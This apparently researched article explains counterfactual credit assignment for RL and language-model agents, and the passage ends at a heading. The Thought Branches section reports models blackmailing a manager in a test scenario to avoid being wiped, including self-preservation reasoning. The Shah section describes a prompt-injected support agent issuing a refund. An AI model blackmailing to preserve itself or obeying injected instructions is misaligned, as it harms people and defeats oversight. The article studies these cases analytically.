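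For a single step, we can calculate the bounds by hand. Let p be the probability of what happened under the action taken, and q the probability of some outcome under the alternative. With no further assumptions, the chance that the alternative would have led to that outcome is between

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

Our patient died on treatment A, which fails 40% of the time, so p = 0.4. The table compares three alternatives.

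| Alternative | Usual survival rate | Bounds for this patient | With stability | With separate noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 75% to 100% | 75% | 90% |
| C | 70% | 25% to 100% | 25% | 70% |
| D | 20% | 0% to 50% | 0% | 20% |

B was a better option for this patient than D under every causal model, because even B's lowest value is above D's highest. B is better than C for patients in general, but we can't rank the two for this patient, because C might have saved everyone who dies on A and B only three quarters of them.

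The bounds are narrow when the recorded outcome was likely and wide when it was rare. This is a drawback because rare failures are often the events that people most want to explain. If the courier crossed the bridge successfully, which happens 90% of the time, the chance that the ford would also have worked is between 56% and 67%. If the crossing failed, the chance is anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, make such bounds practical for whole decision processes. An earlier exact method needed a separate unknown for every way of assigning a next state to each combination of state and action. For a grid of 16 cells with four actions, that means 16⁶⁴ unknowns, or about 10⁷⁷. Lally and colleagues prove that short formulas give the same bounds from only the probabilities for the recorded step and the alternative.

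To narrow the bounds, they assume stability and counterfactual monotonicity. The second condition means that an outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the replay than in an ordinary forecast, and one that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely. Gumbel-max can violate this condition. In one of their examples, an outcome was possible but did not occur, and Gumbel-max raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.65.

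The table shows the average width of the bounds on a single transition, leaving out transitions that the bounds rule out completely.

| Environment | No assumptions | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, moves 90% reliable | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 |
| Grid world, moves 40% reliable | 0.646 | 0.552 |

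The two assumptions make little difference, especially for sepsis. A width of 0.14 matters here because a sepsis patient can move to many different states, and some of these transitions have probabilities as low as 0.0001. The uncertainty also builds up over the steps of a run.

### How much uncertainty more data can remove

These widths apply only when the transition probabilities are known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in estimating them. It puts a Clopper-Pearson interval around each probability and calculates bounds that cover every set of probabilities within those intervals and every compatible causal model that meets its two assumptions. With the paper's settings, the true counterfactual probabilities all lie within the bounds with at least 90% confidence.

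In the more reliable grid world, they bounded the total reward that an optimal policy would have earned in each of 100 recorded runs. The table shows the average bounds. The policy's true expected reward is 333.

| Data used to estimate the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 | 148 |
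| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data can't reduce the width below 138, because that part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the causal model. In the less reliable grid world, the bounds are −192 and 102 even with exact probabilities. But the bounds for a whole run may be wider than necessary, since they can combine transition probabilities from causal models that couldn't all be true at once.

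Wide bounds can still help with choosing actions. Lally and colleagues look for policies that maximize the guaranteed value, which is the expected reward under the least favorable model within the bounds. In their 2025 tests on sepsis, where the reward at each step ranges from −1,000 for death to 1,000 for discharge, the guaranteed value averaged 1,660 for these robust policies and −85 for policies that assumed Gumbel-max. The robust policies score higher by design, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of causal model. In a replay of one run that had ended in disaster, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average across a sample of models, though neither policy reliably improved on the original outcome.

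The 2026 version also finds the smallest number of changed actions that guarantees a chosen expected reward. It counts changes as Tsirtsis and colleagues do, but plans for the least favorable model. In one grid-world run, the agent had walked into a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most replays, but the agent never reached the goal. With two changes, it reached the goal in more than 60% of replays, even under an unfavorable model. So the number of decisions that "caused" the failure depends on whether the user wanted the agent to avoid the fire or to reach the goal.

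Gumbel-max often gave fewer changes than the bounds did, particularly in the more reliable grid world and the aircraft task. Those changes might not have been enough under another causal model that fits the same data.

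## Sharing credit among actions: separating skill from luck

A two-digit lock opens only if both digits are right. An agent dials both correctly, and the lock opens. If we change only the first digit, the lock stays shut, so the first digit has a contribution score of 1. By the same test, the second digit also scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although there was only one success.

The opposite happens in the hot-water plan, where boiling and microwaving each score 0 because either is enough. Testing one action at a time gives too much credit to actions that work only together and too little to actions that can replace each other.

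### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who earn it together. Let v(S) be the expected outcome when we keep the recorded actions in the set S and replace the rest. We start with every action replaced, restore the recorded ones one at a time, and note how much each adds. An action's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders:

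φₜ = Σ [|S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T!] · [v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S)]

Here T is the number of actions, and the sum runs over every set S of actions that doesn't contain action t. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the actions in S come before t.

We can restore the lock's two digits in either order. The digit we restore first adds 0, and the one we restore last adds 1. Each digit is first in one order and last in the other, so its Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. Boiling and microwaving also get 1/2 each, because whichever we restore first heats the water and the other then adds nothing.

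Shapley credits always add up to the total effect, and an action that never changes the outcome gets none. But the Shapley value doesn't reliably identify wasted steps. In the courier's six-step plan, picking up the crate and shelving it are useless as a pair because the crate isn't part of the delivery, yet each step gets 2/15 of the credit, for a total of about 27%.

The Shapley value also differs from the advantage. Suppose the agent normally dials at random, so each digit is right 10% of the time, and this time both are right. The table compares three ways of crediting the digits, using random digits as replacements.

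| Measure | First digit | Second digit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one digit at a time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Advantage | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Shapley value | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

The advantage assigns credit in the order the agent acted. With a two-digit lock, the first correct digit raises the chance of opening it from 0.01 to 0.1, and the second raises it from 0.1 to 1, so the second gets nearly all the credit. The Shapley value averages the credit each digit gets in this order and in the reverse order.

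### Looking back from the outcome

Researchers in reinforcement learning first tried to improve credit assignment by using what happened later in the run. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, condition on a later state or on the total return. Their method estimates how likely it is that the agent took action a, given what happened afterwards, and divides this by the policy's usual probability:

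P(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely. The courier takes the bridge on 50% of its trips, but 60% of its successful deliveries go over the bridge, so the ratio is 1.2. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by the overall success rate of 0.75 gives 0.15, which is the bridge's advantage. With these ratios, the agent can use one run to update its estimates for every action, including those it didn't take. Credit also no longer has to shrink with the time between an action and its reward.

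The ratio is hard to learn because it depends on the policy, which keeps changing during training. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) found that the estimates lag behind the policy and that building the current policy into them helps.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) instead conditions the baseline on a learned summary of the future that contains no information about the agent's action. In the paper's example, Alice plays soccer badly, but her team wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. A win earns 1 and a loss earns −1. An ordinary baseline is the average result with an average teammate, which is 0, so the win reinforces all of Alice's mistakes. If teams with Megan win 95% of their games, a baseline that includes Megan's skill is 0.9, and the win reinforces Alice's actions by only 0.1.

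The summary must leave out the effects of Alice's own play, because otherwise the baseline would include the contribution it is supposed to reveal. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the learning updates are correct on average and the estimated advantage is no noisier than the usual one.

Conditioning on a later state gives noisy estimates when the state includes too much detail. Suppose the ford leaves mud on the courier's wheels. If the courier arrives with muddy wheels, it must have used the ford, so the ratio minus 1 is 1 for the ford and −1 for the bridge. If it arrives clean, the signs are reversed. The average over many runs is still right, but a single run is uninformative. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) address this in *Would I have gotten that reward?* with a method called counterfactual contribution analysis, which conditions on the reward itself or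 on the object that produced it. Every delivery then gives the bridge the same 0.2, with or without mud.

None of the three methods divides credit among actions that work together. Given that the lock opened, both digits must have been right. The return-based version of hindsight credit assignment therefore gives each digit 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9, and the total is again 1.8.

### Replaying a run with some actions replaced

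Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, combine the Shapley value with replays of a recorded run. They adapt a general method for explaining outcomes from Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim's *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (2025). They want credit to meet four requirements:

- **Causal admissibility:** An action that doesn't affect the outcome gets no credit.
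- **Causal power:** An action that does affect the outcome gets some credit, positive or negative.
- **Causal normality:** If two actions have the same effects, more credit goes to the one whose outcome-changing alternatives are more likely. Dialing the right digit out of ten earns more than dialing the right one out of two.
- **Causal effect scaling:** With the same alternatives, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

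Li and colleagues state that their credits always meet all four, but the second can fail. Suppose a lamp starts off and has two switches, each of which toggles it. The agent flips both, so the lamp ends up off. Leaving out either flip would have left the lamp on, so both flips affect the outcome. But if we start with neither flip and restore them one at a time, a flip adds 1 when restored first and −1 when restored second, so each gets a credit of 0. They prove only that at least one term in the Shapley average is not 0, and other terms can cancel it.

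To compute the credits, a program chooses a set of steps to replace and replays the run from its first state:

- At a chosen step, it draws an action from a baseline policy.
- At any other step, it reuses the recorded action if the replay is in the recorded state. Otherwise it draws an action from the agent's own policy.
- If both the state and the action match the record, it reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise it draws new ones from the simulator.

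The recorded return minus the replay's return is the joint contribution of the replaced actions. The Shapley value then divides this total among them.

### Luck in a single run

The last replay rule assumes that each combination of state and action has its own independent noise. Li and colleagues note that any Markov decision process has a causal model of this kind. But other causal models fit the same data, as with the treatments in the sepsis simulator, and can produce different credits.

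Li and colleagues designed a problem called SkillLuck to separate skill from luck. The agent's first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, one of the two possible last actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss sets the reward to 1 or 0 regardless of the last action, so that action should get no credit.

Suppose an agent that acts at random takes the luck branch and wins. If we replace its last action with a random one, the action changes half the time. When it changes, the replay rule calls for a new coin toss, which loses half the time. The replay therefore wins only 75% of the time, and the last action gets credit for a win it didn't affect. The table gives the exact Shapley values under this rule and under one that keeps the original coin toss, with the agent's own random policy as the baseline.

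| Recorded run | First action, new toss | Last action, new toss | First action, same toss | Last action, same toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, won | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, won | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, lost | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the published rule, the last action on the luck branch gets zero credit only on average. Keeping the same coin toss makes its credit zero in every run but violates the assumption of independent noise.

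Li and colleagues also predict that the first action gets more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. This holds on average across luck-branch runs, but not for winning ones, where the first action gets 0.19 or 0.25, compared with 0.125 on the skill branch. When the coin came up heads, the luck branch was a good choice, although the agent couldn't have known that.

Another of their examples doesn't fit the independence assumption. A coin adds 100 to the return if it lands heads, and the agent's action adds 1. Li and colleagues give the action a credit of 1 with no variance, which requires the replay to keep the same toss. Suppose the replay leaves out the agent's action and tosses the coin again. The average difference in return is then 51 if the recorded toss was heads and −49 if it was tails. These still average 1, so the assumption matters less for training on many runs than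 for explaining one. A user who knows that the action can't affect the coin should keep the recorded toss.

### Estimating every credit from the same replay

A long run has too many sets of actions to replay them all, so the program replays only a sample. Li and colleagues save time by using each replay to update the credit of every action. If a replay replaces k of the T actions, its result has a weight of 1/(T · C(T − 1, k − 1)) in the credit of each replaced action and −1/(T · C(T − 1, k)) in the credit of each of the others, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n.

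In the lock, with wrong digits as replacements, these weights are all 1/2 or −1/2. Replacing the first digit, the second, or both lowers the return by 1, so the first digit's credit is 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2.

The program mostly draws sets that contain very few or nearly all of the actions, because these have the largest weights. It divides each result by the probability of drawing that set. One replay takes T steps and updates T credits, so the work per replay is proportional to the run's length. The program can also shorten replays with a learned value function, as with ordinary rollouts.

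A single replay gives a very noisy estimate. For the lock, each of the three sets has a 1/3 chance of being drawn, so each digit's estimated credit is either 1.5 or −1.5, while the correct value is 0.5. Even an action with no effect can get a large estimated credit from one replay. These errors average out over long training, but explaining a single run requires many replays. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 for the lock would take about 5,000.

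### Whether the best policy stays the same

An agent that learns from credits instead of rewards should still end up with the policy that earns the highest return. Li and colleagues prove this using the fact that a run's credits add up to its return minus the return with every action replaced. If the baseline is a fixed policy, the average return with every action replaced is a constant, so a policy that maximizes the average total credit also maximizes the average return.

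In training, however, the baseline is the agent's own current policy. The recorded run and the fully replaced run then have the same average return, so the average total credit is 0 for every policy, and maximizing it can't identify the best one.

Li and colleagues also argue that credits and returns produce the same learning updates on average. Each update makes an action more or less likely in proportion to that action's credit. But their proof treats every update as if it used the run's total credit, which can give a different result. When the agent dials the lock at random and gets the first digit right, the correct second digit has an advantage of 0.9 but a credit of 0.495, so its update is only 55% as large as the proof implies.

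A weaker version of the result still holds. With the agent's own policy as the baseline, replacing an action makes a difference on average only if the replay is still in the recorded state. An action's average credit is therefore its discounted advantage multiplied by a factor that reflects how often the replay is still in that state. The factor is always positive, so actions that are better than the policy's average still get positive credit. An agent that can adjust its choices separately in each state should move towards the same best policy. The guarantee is less clear for a neural network, where a change that improves choices in one state may worsen them in another.

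### Learning from the credits

Li and colleagues built the credits into the PPO learning algorithm and called the result φ-PPO. It also uses prioritized trajectory replay, training more often on the parts of earlier runs where actions had large credits.

They tested it on a version of SkillLuck with 100 steps, where only the first action and the last action on the skill branch matter. With a perfect last action, the skill branch has an expected return of about 0.91 and the luck branch 0.45. With a random last action, the two branches are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by choosing skill until it has learned the right last action. They trained 50 agents for each method and noise level, for up to 3,000 runs each. An agent succeeded if it chose the best action more than 90% of the time in every state that mattered, for 200 runs in a row.

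Without added noise, several existing methods did as well as φ-PPO or better. When each reward included noise with a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO did best, while ordinary PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, failed. Hindsight credit assignment failed even without noise, because both branches end in states that look the same, so the final state doesn't reveal the first action.

Li and colleagues say φ-PPO succeeds because the recorded run and its replay share noise, which cancels when we subtract one return from the other. But under their replay rule, a replay that switches branches enters different states and gets new noise at every step. This noise alone would make the two returns differ by about 40, far more than the 0.45 at stake. So canceling noise can't explain how the agent learned to choose the skill branch, unless the simulator shared noise between branches.

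In a related test, only the first of 100 actions mattered, and each reward had noise with a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 training attempts per method, φ-PPO succeeded 100% of the time, REINFORCE about 58% and PPO about 5%. The replays doubled the number of simulated steps per run, but φ-PPO needed only a quarter as many runs as PPO, so it used about half as many simulated steps overall.

The Combinatorial Lock tests whether an agent can learn a long sequence in which every action matters. At each step, the agent can continue for no immediate reward or take a shortcut that ends the run. Continuing to the end earns about twice as much as any shortcut. A random agent would complete the longest, 25-step version about once in 34 million runs. Li and colleagues therefore gave every method one recorded success to learn from, so the experiment tests whether a method can learn from a success,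 not whether it can find one.

Twenty agents were trained per method at each lock length. Only φ-PPO with prioritized replay still worked beyond 10 steps, and every existing method had collapsed by 15. The performance of φ-PPO with prioritized replay also fell on the longest locks, because a replay with several random replacements almost never reaches the end.

Removing prioritized replay made φ-PPO fail on longer locks, because failed runs crowded out the recorded success. Li and colleagues report that adding prioritized replay to ordinary PPO didn't work either, although the plot in their May 2026 preprint has no curve for that combination. If both results hold, the agent needs both the credits and prioritized replay.

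The method used 16 replays per run here, so it simulated 17 times as many steps as ordinary training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that φ-PPO needed fewer runs than the other methods but not less simulation overall. It also needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, and they have not yet tested it on Atari games or simulated robots.

### How the baseline policy changes the credits

Even exact credits depend on the baseline policy. The table shows the credits for the same successful run of the two-digit lock under four baselines.

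| Baseline policy | First digit | Second digit |
|---|---|---|
| Always dials wrong digits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dials both digits at random | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Knows the first digit and guesses the second | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always dials the right digits | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows what an expert agent gets if its own policy is the baseline. As with the courier that always takes the bridge, this baseline works for training the agent but not for explaining its success.

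Li and colleagues show the same effect in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. They used 4,096 replays to score a perfect run of 13 steps. With random actions as the baseline, the credits were nearly equal until the agent opened the door, then declined because a random agent near the goal sometimes reaches it by chance.

The second baseline walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls. It already takes the right actions once the door is open, so the agent's steps after that point got almost no credit. The credit went in equal shares to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline couldn't match. The first baseline helps explain why the agent did better than chance, and the second helps identify what it could do that a simple navigator couldn't. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026),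 a survey of credit assignment for language models, similarly warns that when methods replace one step with a default, changing the default changes what they estimate.

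## Language-model agents: replaying a run from one step

For an agent built on a language model, each action is a sentence of reasoning or a tool call, such as a web search or a file edit. The goal is a correct answer or a passed test. Researchers usually compare an action with others the same model could have written in its place. Random actions are a poor baseline because the model would never write a random string of words.

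To find such alternatives, we cut the run off just before the step and let the model continue. Models choose their words partly at random, so each continuation can turn out differently. Researchers call this resampling, and they call each continuation a rollout. If the model is only reasoning, the text so far is the whole state, so we can return to it without a simulator. If the model is an agent that edits files or sends emails, we also need a way to restore everything it has changed outside the text.

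### Sentences that come back after removal

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to study why models blackmail someone in a test scenario. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the emails that a manager is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail. They cut each run before every sentence and generated 100 continuations from each cut. Another model sorted the continuations into six kinds of response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

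They measure a sentence's importance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

importance = Σ P′(x) · ln(P′(x) / P(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of response x when the sentence stays, and P′(x) is its probability when the model writes something with a different meaning in its place. Suppose the model blackmails the manager 80% of the time with the sentence and 60% without it. The importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. If the rate without the sentence is 96% instead, the importance is about 0.11. The measure works with more than two outcomes, but unlike a contribution score, it doesn't show whether the sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

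By this measure, all kinds of sentences were about equally important. One reason is that a model often writes a removed idea again a few sentences later. Suppose a run that contains a certain plan ends in blackmail 90% of the time, and a run without it 10% of the time. If we remove the plan once and the model writes it again in 80% of continuations, the blackmail rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The plan then seems to raise the rate by only 16 percentage points, although its full effect is 80. A single replacement can also assign the effect to the wrong sentence. The first mention of the plan scores low because the model has many sentences left in which to repeat it, while a later mention may score higher only because fewer sentences remain.

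Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling whenever the idea returns. They call the number of replacements needed to remove it its "resilience". They then recompute the importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears. Self-preservation statements, such as that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four replacements. Their recomputed importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a change of two to four percentage points if the blackmail rate is near 50%. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more influence.

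The result for plans is less surprising than it looks, because a model that plans to send a threatening email is already close to blackmail. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because people might easily take statements about self-preservation as the model's motive. But Macar and colleagues don't regard it as proof that self-preservation played no part, because a model's internal processing may not show up in its text.

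### Choosing a replacement the model could have written

The choice of replacement matters as much as the number of replacements. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or runs had almost no effect on the final decision. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model write many candidates at the insertion point and picked one with the intended meaning. Some of these insertions eliminated blackmail. An edit that the model would never have made can therefore make its reasoning look less influential than it is.

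For yes-or-no decisions, they use a signed measure called advantage, which is the chance of a "yes" just after a sentence minus the chance just before it. They applied it to a small model, Qwen3-8B, as it decided whether to interview job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", its final answer was no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Calling a candidate overqualified did make rejection more likely.

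Sometimes no single sentence accounts for the outcome. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains of reasoning that arrived at the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied longer and longer openings of each chain into a prompt without the hint and resampled the rest. As the openings got longer, the rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. A list of the most important sentences would explain little about such a run.

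With 100 rollouts per sentence, a chain of 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations, so Macar and colleagues recommend the method for analyzing runs afterward rather than monitoring them live.

### Why early steps look important

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies resampling to agents that use tools. In the main example, a customer sends a support agent a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The developer wants to know which step to fix.

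Shah's program keeps everything before a chosen step, has the model resample that step, and runs the agent to the end many times. The step's effect is the difference between the observed failure and the failure rate in these reruns. The program can also force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the agent's history or switch to another model.

Redrawing one step also redraws every later one, so the measured effect may come from a later step. Suppose the agent decides to issue the refund 30% of the time, however it looked up the order, and always carries out its decision. If we redraw the decision in a failed run, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, so the effect is 0.7. If we redraw the lookup, the agent also makes a new decision, and the effect is again 0.7. The lookup appears as important as the decision, although it made no difference to the outcome.

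Shah's remedy is to blame the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which Shah calls the point of commitment. Resampling the payment changes nothing because the agent has already decided, so the rule correctly picks the decision.

The answer can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent had a 5% chance of backing out at the moment of payment. With 20 reruns, an effect that small would usually be indistinguishable from zero, and the rule would still attribute the outcome to the decision. With 1,000 reruns, the effect would almost certainly be detectable, and the rule would attribute the outcome to the payment instead, which is a worse explanation even though the estimates are more accurate.

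We can avoid this by taking each step's effect and subtracting the effect of the next step. In the original example, the lookup gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 and the decision gets 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. If the agent can still back out, redrawing the decision gives a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and an effect of 0.715. Subtracting the payment's effect of 0.05 leaves 0.665 for the decision, and the payment gets 0.05. More reruns only make these figures more precise. These differences are the steps' advantages, with failure as the outcome.

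### Testing the method on planted causes

Shah tested the program on small simulated processes with known answers. In a three-step process where only the middle step was decisive, the rule found that step. Another process fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong 30% of the time, so a fresh run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and the two steps together account for 0.91 of an observed failure. The table compares the exact scores with Shah's estimates of the Shapley values, which split the credit equally between joint causes.

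| Measure | First cause | Second cause | Irrelevant step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the step and everything after it | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Subtract the next step's effect | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value, estimated by Shah | 0.44 | 0.45 | About 0 | 0.909 |

The point-of-commitment rule would assign all the blame to the second cause, even though both were necessary for the failure. The Shapley estimates are close to the exact values, so the program computes what it is supposed to. But the tests don't show how well it works on real agents, which have longer runs and failures whose true causes are unknown.

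If an agent has access to a real payment system, every replay could issue another refund. Shah leaves tools with side effects out of scope and uses imitation tools in the demonstrations. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay as the strongest kind of evidence about what a step contributed, but add that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services limit its precision. They also note that the recorded text alone is not enough to reconstruct the original situation.

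An agent may act differently when replayed from an exact copy of the situation. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even when random sampling is switched off, partly because the result depends on what other requests the server is processing. Shah's program therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. Unlike the Gumbel-max replays of sepsis patients, which kept the original chance events, these replays sample new words at random after the change, so they estimate the effects of interventions, not counterfactuals.

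Comparing the original run and the replay step by step is rarely possible either. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options. After a single step, the two runs had too little in common to compare. Comparing only the final outcomes avoids this problem.

### Finding the error by reading the record

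Giving a language model the record of a failed run and asking where it went wrong takes less computation than replaying the run. The usual test is Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated teams and average 8.7 steps, and 58 come from hand-built systems and average 51.6. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

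In one run, the agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, since step 19 only repeated the wrong count.

The percentages in the table show how often each method found the exact step. The highest overall score is the 52.7% that Deng and colleagues reported in October. The newest score is from *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in late November. Its method builds a graph of how errors could have spread through the run, then has a language model propose repairs and judge whether they would work, without rerunning anything. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), also from November, selects the steps that contributed to the final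 answer and shows the model mainly those.

| Method | Model | Short runs | Long runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Not separated | Not separated | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8% | 29.3% | 46.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 24.1% | 38.0% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the methods use different models and Luo and colleagues also give the model the correct answer to the task. All of them are much higher than the accuracy of guessing, which is about 11% in a run of 8.7 steps and 2% in a run of 51.6. They are also well above the 14% that Shah cites as the best result. But even the best method picks the wrong step in nearly half of the runs. It names the responsible agent correctly 72.3% of the time and gets within three steps of the error 71.7% of the time.

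A stronger model doesn't necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues tried their method with five models and found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the same for models that simply read the record and answer. Luo and colleagues' method scored 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, slightly less than with GLM-5.3-Flash.

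A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, deliberately inserts errors into runs, which removes some of the uncertainty about the right answer. Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time on 300 of its text-only runs. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), methods already score close to perfectly on the benchmark's single-agent runs. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the higher scores may not carry over to ordinary failures.

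Reading a run takes far less computation than replaying it. The method by Luo and colleagues uses about 7,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a single model call per run. But whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened after a correction, and a method that only reads the run can only guess at that. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether correcting the steps they identify makes the agents succeed. Deng and colleagues offer indirect evidence that their diagnoses are useful. When they used the diagnoses to improve an agent's written instructions, its accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original improvement process.

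The definition also differs from Shah's in replacing the mistaken step with a correct one, rather than with another action sampled from the same model. If a model makes the same mistake on 99% of attempts, correcting it may rescue the run, but resampling will rarely help. Correcting the step is more useful for finding what to repair, while resampling is more useful for finding where the run could have gone differently without any repair.

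### Forking a software task to train an agent

Software tasks are well suited to replay, because a program can restore a copy of the code and run the tests again. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use this to train an agent that fixes bugs in real projects. After each run, their program picks up to four steps and returns to the state before each of them. The model takes a different action there and continues to the end. If R is 1 when the final code passes the tests and 0 when it fails, the credit for the original action is

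credit = R(original run) − R(forked run)

The other steps get the same credit as under GRPO, the standard algorithm. GRPO credits every step in a run with the run's result minus the average result of eight attempts at the same task, so a useful search and a careless edit in the same run get equal credit.

For a step chosen in advance, the credit from a fork equals, on average, the reach probability after the original action minus the average reach probability after the alternatives, with each alternative weighted by how likely the program is to draw it. For the courier that takes the bridge and the ford equally often, the bridge's credit would average 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is twice its advantage. The result also depends on restoring the state exactly and on the software responding the same way each time.

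However, the program picks the steps after the run is over, choosing those where the model was most uncertain and favoring edits and commands over reading files. If failed runs tend to contain many uncertain edits near the end, these would crowd out the early steps. The program would then fork an early step mostly in runs that went on to succeed, so that step's average credit would be too high. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this selection makes their training give some steps more weight than others, and that they have no guarantee it converges.

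A single fork is weak evidence about an action's contribution. If the original action has a 60% chance of success and the alternative 40%, the credit is 1 with probability 0.36 and 0 with probability 0.48. With probability 0.16 it is −1, even though the original action is better. The average credit is 0.2, the difference between the two success rates, but estimating it reliably takes many forks. The full training used 24,000 original runs.

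### Whether the forks are worth their cost

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model far from the frontier, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real software projects. Forking raised the success rate from 36.4% to 41.7% with the same number of original runs, but it also increased GPU time from 188 to 321 hours.

The fairer comparison gives both methods the same time on the same hardware. After about 40 hours on eight GPUs, the agent trained with forks solved 41.7% of the tasks and the one trained with GRPO solved 36.7%. GRPO completed 37,824 runs in that time, compared with 24,000 for training with forks. The extra runs raised GRPO's success rate by only 0.3 points, so the forks were a much better use of the time. A frontier model might not gain as much, since it already solves many of the tasks that a small model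 fails.

Another experiment tested whether the forks help by assigning credit or by finding better runs to learn from. With 48 hours of GPU time per method, GRPO reached 33.3%, replacing the original run with a fork whenever the fork did better reached 34.4%, and using the forks to assign credit reached 36.2%. Assigning credit therefore seems to account for most of the gain.

The advantage depends on how many resources it takes to restore a state. In a smaller test with one training run per setting, GRPO scored 33.4%. The method with forks scored 36.2% when restoring and replaying a state took the normal amount of resources, 34.8% at twice that amount and 33.2% at four times. The researchers had removed tasks that gave inconsistent results when they ran them three times. In an environment that restores states imperfectly, averaging more forks would reduce random errors but not systematic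 ones. For example, if a restored copy always lacked a file that the agent had downloaded, every alternative that needed the file would look worse than it was.

### Errors that make no measurable difference

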